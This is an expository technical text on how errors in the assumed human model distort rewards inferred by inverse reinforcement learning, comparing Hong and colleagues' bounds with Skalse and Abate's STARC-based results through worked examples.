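The second result is positive, but it requires an assumption about how the likelihood depends on the reward. A policy is strongly log-concave if, for every action in every state, the curve of the action's log-probability against the reward parameter bends downwards at a rate of at least some positive number c. If the average curve over all the data peaks at θ̃, moving a distance x from the peak lowers the log-likelihood per action by at least (c/2)x².

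Under this assumption, Hong and colleagues prove that

E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[D(π\*‖π̃)].

The left side averages over possible sets of demonstrations. The right side averages the divergence over the states the person visits, using only her true reward. The model can therefore be wrong about states she never visits, or about people with other rewards, without weakening the bound.

With unlimited data, the true reward under the assumed model fits her behaviour worse than a perfect description would, by exactly the average divergence. The inferred reward cannot fit better than a perfect description, so it fits better than the true reward by at most that divergence. Strong log-concavity means that it also fits better by at least c/2 times the squared distance between the two rewards. That squared distance is therefore at most 2/c times the average divergence.

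If c = 0.5 and the average divergence is 0.05, the expected squared error is at most (2/0.5) × 0.05 = 0.2, so the typical error is at most 0.45. In a choice between S and L with β = 2, c is 0.5 if the learner knows that d lies between −0.88 and 0.88. If the true d is 0.5, the model predicts that the person chooses L 73.1% of the time. If a bias lowers the actual share to 58.4%, the divergence is 0.05 and the learner infers d = 0.17. The squared error is then 0.11, well below the bound of 0.2.

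It is less clear whether real policies are strongly log-concave. Hong and colleagues explain intuitively that once an action becomes less attractive as a reward parameter rises, it must not become more attractive again as the parameter rises further. In their counterexample, a three-by-three grid, going up from the centre is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. One upward move then fits two separate ranges of θ, and a slightly wrong model could switch the learner's estimate from one range to the other.

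The condition also fails whenever the data leave some combination of weights undetermined. For example, choices between S and L determine only 2p − l, not each weight separately. The likelihood is then flat in one direction, so c is zero and the bound is infinite. Hong and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that a learner with the correct human model would recover only the true reward. Their bound therefore does not cover errors from partial identifiability or small samples.

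They apply the bound to two biases, for people who are otherwise noisily optimal. For someone with false beliefs about what actions do, the average divergence is at most

2|A|R_max Δ / (1 − γ)²,

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward per step, and Δ is the largest total difference between the believed and real probabilities of an action's outcomes. For a myopic person who discounts by γ\* when the learner assumes γ̃, it is at most

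2|A|R_max |γ̃ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*)).

In both cases the limit is proportional to the bias, but its values are too large to be useful. With five actions, a maximum reward of 3, an assumed discount factor of 0.98 and a true one of 0.97, the second formula gives a limit of 500 on the divergence. If the unknown reward lies between 1 and 4, its squared error can't exceed 9 even without the formula.

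### Gridworlds, a lunar lander and ten people

Hong and colleagues also measured the relationship between model error and reward error directly. Their first tests used three gridworlds of eight by four squares, each with a distant goal, lava and a nearer waypoint with a reward of 1. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The true reward for reaching the goal was 3, and the learner had to infer it from 64 candidate values between 1 and 4. The researchers calculated how often the simulated person would visit each state, so these tests had no sampling error.

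One group of simulated people underestimated how often moves go wrong, so they headed for the goal even when the route was dangerous and a safe waypoint was close. A myopic group preferred the waypoint. For both biases, a small divergence from the assumed model led to a small reward error, and the error grew less than proportionally with the divergence. The same degree of underestimation caused a larger reward error in one gridworld than in the others, but it also caused a larger divergence there. Divergence therefore predicted the reward error better than the strength of the bias did.

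The second set of tests used Lunar Lander, a game in which a player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position, and the learner assumed the player was near-optimal. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines accelerate the craft. Others were still learning, which the researchers simulated by stopping their training early. Small divergences again led to small errors.

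In the final test, ten people played a version of the game with simplified controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, particularly when the pad was off-centre. The researchers trained one policy to imitate all ten players and used it as the true human policy. They then gradually moved the learner's model from near-optimal play towards this policy, and the reward error fell as the model improved.

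This is encouraging but limited evidence about real people. The ten players belonged to the researchers' own laboratory, and the test demonstrations came from the imitation policy. The last model in the series was the policy that generated the data, so the error had to be small at that end. The test also showed that the error did not jump suddenly earlier in the series. Every experiment had only one unknown parameter, which avoids the flat directions that appear when a learner infers several weights from limited choices.

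### Which departures from the model are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly when a learner can have a wrong model of a person and still infer the right reward. The assumed human model f and the person's real way of deciding g each turn a reward into a policy. With unlimited demonstrations, the learner knows the person's policy g(R\*), where R\* is the person's true reward. It returns some reward R_H for which f(R_H) is the same policy. The model f is robust to g if every reward the learner could return is equivalent to R\*. They also require that f can produce every policy that g can, because otherwise some behaviour would fit no reward under f.

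They use two standards of equivalence. The weaker requires two rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order. The stronger standard matters when a robot cannot achieve the best policy and has to choose among the others. Two rewards meet it exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, positive rescaling, and shifts of reward between the possible outcomes of an action that leave its average reward unchanged.

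The results cover the familiar optimal and Boltzmann-rational models of a person, and a third called maximum causal entropy. In the third, the person maximizes her reward plus a bonus, weighted by α, for acting unpredictably. Such a person tends to avoid plans that a single mistake would ruin. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller who takes a direct train although a route with several changes would be slightly faster.

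| Assumed model | When the inferred reward has the right optimal policies | When it ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Only if the model is exactly right | Not guaranteed even then |
| Boltzmann-rational | If she takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | If she is Boltzmann-rational, whatever her β |
| Maximum causal entropy | If she acts as the model predicts for some reward with the same optimal policies | If she maximizes causal entropy, whatever her α |

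A learner that uses the Boltzmann model can tolerate far more mistakes in the demonstrations than one that assumes the person is optimal. If it can assign any reward to any transition, it can explain every policy that takes each action sometimes. It infers an action's value from its frequency, so it considers the person's most frequent action the best. If that action really is the best, irregular mistakes elsewhere don't matter. In the cup task, if a person who wants L demonstrates it just 51% of the time, the learner still finds the right route, but at 30% it finds the wrong one.

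A learner with only two or three features has fewer ways to explain her behaviour. Her mistakes may follow a pattern that no candidate reward reproduces exactly, and then this guarantee doesn't apply.

The last column differs from the finding by Ghosal and colleagues that overestimating β does a lot of harm because the two results rest on different assumptions. Skalse and Abate assume unlimited demonstrations and rewards of any size, so a wrong β only makes the inferred reward larger or smaller. Ghosal and colleagues found the harm when they inferred rewards of fixed size from a handful of choices.

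Skalse and Abate later asked whether other human models would tolerate as few mistakes. They show that if a model is continuous, meaning that small changes in the reward cause small changes in behaviour, its predictions can be independent of the size of the reward only if it predicts the same behaviour for every reward. If halving the reward never changed the predicted behaviour, we could halve any reward until it was almost zero, so every reward would have to produce the behaviour predicted for zero reward. The predictions of a useful continuous model must therefore depend on the size of the reward. Skalse and Abate conclude that many such models will probably resemble the Boltzmann model, which under the stronger standard tolerates only mistakes about that size.

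### Almost the right discount factor

None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor or to wrong beliefs about what actions do, even under the weaker standard. Skalse and Abate proved this in 2023, using a definition that classed rewards only as equivalent or not equivalent. They presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to a nearly correct reward, but left that question for later work.

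*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) replaces the two verdicts with a distance between rewards called STARC. To calculate it, we remove from each reward everything that potential shaping or shifts between outcomes could have added, rescale what remains to length one, and halve the distance between the two results. The STARC distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A small distance guarantees that optimizing one reward instead of the other does little damage relative to the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes.

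Using this distance, Skalse and Abate prove that a learner with a wrong discount factor, however small the mistake, cannot guarantee that its inferred reward is less than 0.5 from the true one. This holds in any environment where actions affect what happens next. They describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly unrelated rewards. By their formula, rewards 0.5 apart are at an angle of 60 degrees, while perpendicular rewards are about 0.71 apart, so 0.5 is a smaller error than their description suggests, though still a large one.

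Suppose a person can go straight from a start to a finish or stop at a halfway point on the way. We then change the reward, whatever it is, by adding 49.5 for reaching the halfway point and subtracting 50 for going on to the finish. With a discount factor of 0.99, the changes cancel, since 49.5 − 0.99 × 50 = 0, and behaviour stays the same. With a discount factor of 0.95, they add 49.5 − 0.95 × 50 = 2 to the value of stopping halfway, so a one-unit advantage for going straight becomes a one-unit advantage for stopping halfway.

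A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 can't distinguish the original reward from the altered one, even though the two lead to different behaviour at 0.95. Bringing the two discount factors closer doesn't help, because larger additions produce the same reversal. A learner whose prior favours small rewards would be unlikely to choose the altered reward. But that choice would depend on the prior rather than the data, and the prior would mislead the learner if the person's true reward had large parts that nearly cancel.

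Wrong beliefs about the results of actions cause a similar problem. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a slippery grid, where choosing "right" moves the person right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. Suppose one reward gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move. Both give an average of 1 for choosing "right", so demonstrations on the slippery grid can't distinguish them. On a dry floor, where "right" always moves the person straight right, that choice earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

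Even with a correct human model, the inferred reward can be wrong if the robot later works somewhere else. Skalse and Abate show in their longer 2024 paper that a reward learned under one set of dynamics can be as far as possible from the true reward under another, even if the dynamics are nearly the same. Changing the discount factor can have the same effect.

They also prove that no continuous human model guarantees a small STARC distance when the person's policy differs slightly from the predicted one. In the cup task with β = 1, a person with d = 0.01 chooses L 50.25% of the time and one with d = −0.01 chooses it 49.75% of the time, so a change of half a percentage point reverses the inferred preference. Excluding very small rewards doesn't solve this if the learner considers every reward of some fixed size, because a reward of that size can be almost entirely potential shaping, with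 very little real preference. A learner with a few well-chosen features doesn't consider every such reward, so the theorem may not apply to it.

Skalse and Abate also show that a bias is safe for a Boltzmann learner exactly when the person acts just as the assumed model predicts for some reward close to her true one. The false belief about dropping the cup meets the first part of this condition, because it makes her demonstrate as if her weight against length were 2.2 instead of 0.6. Whether it is safe then depends on how close the two rewards are. Their distance is 0.29 under a simplified version of STARC, which rescales the weights (0.6, 0.8) and (2.2, 0.8) to length one and halves the distance between them.

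### Why the two analyses disagree

Hong and colleagues conclude that better human models lead to better rewards, while Skalse and Abate conclude that even very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. Both sets of theorems can hold because they measure error differently and assume different things about what the learner already knows.

If d is 0.01 and the learner infers −0.01, the squared error is 0.0004, but the learner ranks S and L the wrong way round, so the STARC distance is 1. If d is 1 and the learner infers 10, the squared error is 81 and the STARC distance is 0. Skalse and Abate therefore regard the squared error as misleading. STARC is better for predicting which route the robot will choose, but it doesn't measure how much the person loses if the robot takes the wrong route, which is almost nothing when d is 0.01.

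Identifiability matters even more. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best under the correct model. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate this assumption. They also call strong log-concavity an opaque condition that Hong and colleagues leave mostly unexamined. The example with the halfway point shows how closely the two assumptions are related. If the amount added and subtracted there is an unknown parameter, it has no effect on behaviour under the learner's discount factor, so the likelihood is flat in its direction and c is zero. Hong and colleagues' bound on the error from a wrong discount factor then becomes infinite, so it does not contradict Skalse and Abate's result.

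The two analyses also cover different sets of rewards. Hong and colleagues bound the expected error for one person with one true reward. Skalse and Abate require a guarantee that holds for every possible reward, so one contrived pair of rewards can break it. They acknowledge this and suggest considering only rewards that are likely in practice, as long as the true reward is among them. For example, if people value only one event in a task, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best, so a mistake about it may do no harm.

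A learner that weighs a few features and has seen the person choose in varied scenes is close to the case Hong and colleagues describe. A neural network that can assign a separate reward to every transition is closer to the case in Skalse and Abate's theorems. Many reward learners lie between these cases, and neither analysis gives designers a reliable number for how far a wrong human model would distort the rewards those learners infer.

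### Comparisons and mixed feedback

Hong and colleagues' theorems are about demonstrations. Skalse and Abate's framework covers any kind of data that depends on a reward, but their results for specific human models are about policies. Parts of both analyses still apply to comparisons and pooled feedback.

The condition on the most frequent choice applies to comparisons much as it does to demonstrations. A Bradley-Terry learner that can give every recording its own reward will rank the better of two recordings higher if the person usually chooses it. If a bias makes her choose the worse one more often, the learned ranking reverses, as it did in the simulation by Horter and colleagues.

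The proportional bound also applies to a fixed mix of demonstrations and comparisons, with the divergence averaged over both. Suppose the comparisons are sound, so that the true log-odds are 1.39. The divergence is then zero for comparisons and 0.58 for demonstrations, or 0.29 on average. If the learner knows that the log-odds lie between −1.39 and 1.39, c is 0.16 and the squared error can be at most 3.6. The actual squared error of the pooled estimate is 1.4. An error of 3.6 would be large enough to reverse the sign of the log-odds, so the bound doesn't guarantee here that the learner infers the right route.

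Pooling also makes a wrong β more harmful. With one kind of feedback, a wrong β may only rescale the reward, but with two, a wrong ratio between β_D and β_C can change the balance between weights. Suppose the person's weights are 0.6 against length and 0.8 against the laptop penalty, with β_D = 0.5 and β_C = 2, but the learner assumes both are 1. If her demonstrations involve routes that differ only in length, and her comparisons involve recordings that differ only in laptop penalty, the learner infers weights of 0.3 and 1.6.

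It must now choose between S and a detour that is three units longer and avoids a laptop penalty of two. S is better by 0.2 under her true weights, but the detour is better by 2.3 under the inferred weights. No test for conflict would reveal the mistake, because the two kinds of feedback determine separate weights and so cannot contradict each other.

### Using a measured conflict to judge the distortion

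A measured conflict gives a lower limit on how wrong the human model is. Dividing the likelihood-ratio statistic by twice the number of choices gives the average divergence between the person's observed choices and those predicted by the best shared reward. In the cup task this is 10.6 / 80 = 0.13 per choice. Chance alone adds about one to the statistic, so a fairer estimate is 9.6 / 80 = 0.12. The true reward can't fit better than the best shared reward, so if the true reward is among the candidates, the assumed human model must differ from her behaviour by at least about this much per choice on average.

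The conflict between demonstrations and comparisons does not put an upper limit on the divergence, because a bias shared by both adds to the divergence without adding to the conflict. So a designer cannot put 0.13 into Hong and colleagues' formula and treat the result as the largest possible reward error.

In the cup task, the person usually demonstrates S but usually prefers L in comparisons. She can't prefer both routes, so at least one kind of feedback favours the worse one, and a learner that relied on it alone would choose that route. If she had chosen L in 60% of demonstrations and 90% of comparisons, the test might still reject a shared β. But a learner would choose L from either kind of feedback, so this conflict would matter much less if the robot only had to choose between S and L.

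When the reward has several weights, the designer can calculate how sharply the likelihood curves in each direction near the best fit. A small error in the human model can move the estimate furthest in the direction where the likelihood is flattest. With β = 1 and choices between S and L only, c is zero for the two weights. If half the choices come from the second table in the earlier example, which has a different balance of length and laptop penalty, c rises to about 0.11 near the true weights. A divergence of 0.05 then permits a squared error of roughly 0.9, whereas before there was no limit. The second table therefore limits the error in the inferred weights, although it doesn't correct the human model.

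Skalse and Abate recommend examining learned rewards carefully before using them, combining demonstrations with other data, and using planning methods that allow for errors in the reward. A simple way to check pooled feedback is to refit the reward with different proportions of demonstrations and comparisons. In the cup task, the preferred route changes from L to S when demonstrations make up more than 60% of the data. Until the designer finds out why the two kinds of feedback disagree, the robot's route depends on the proportion of each it happened to collect.
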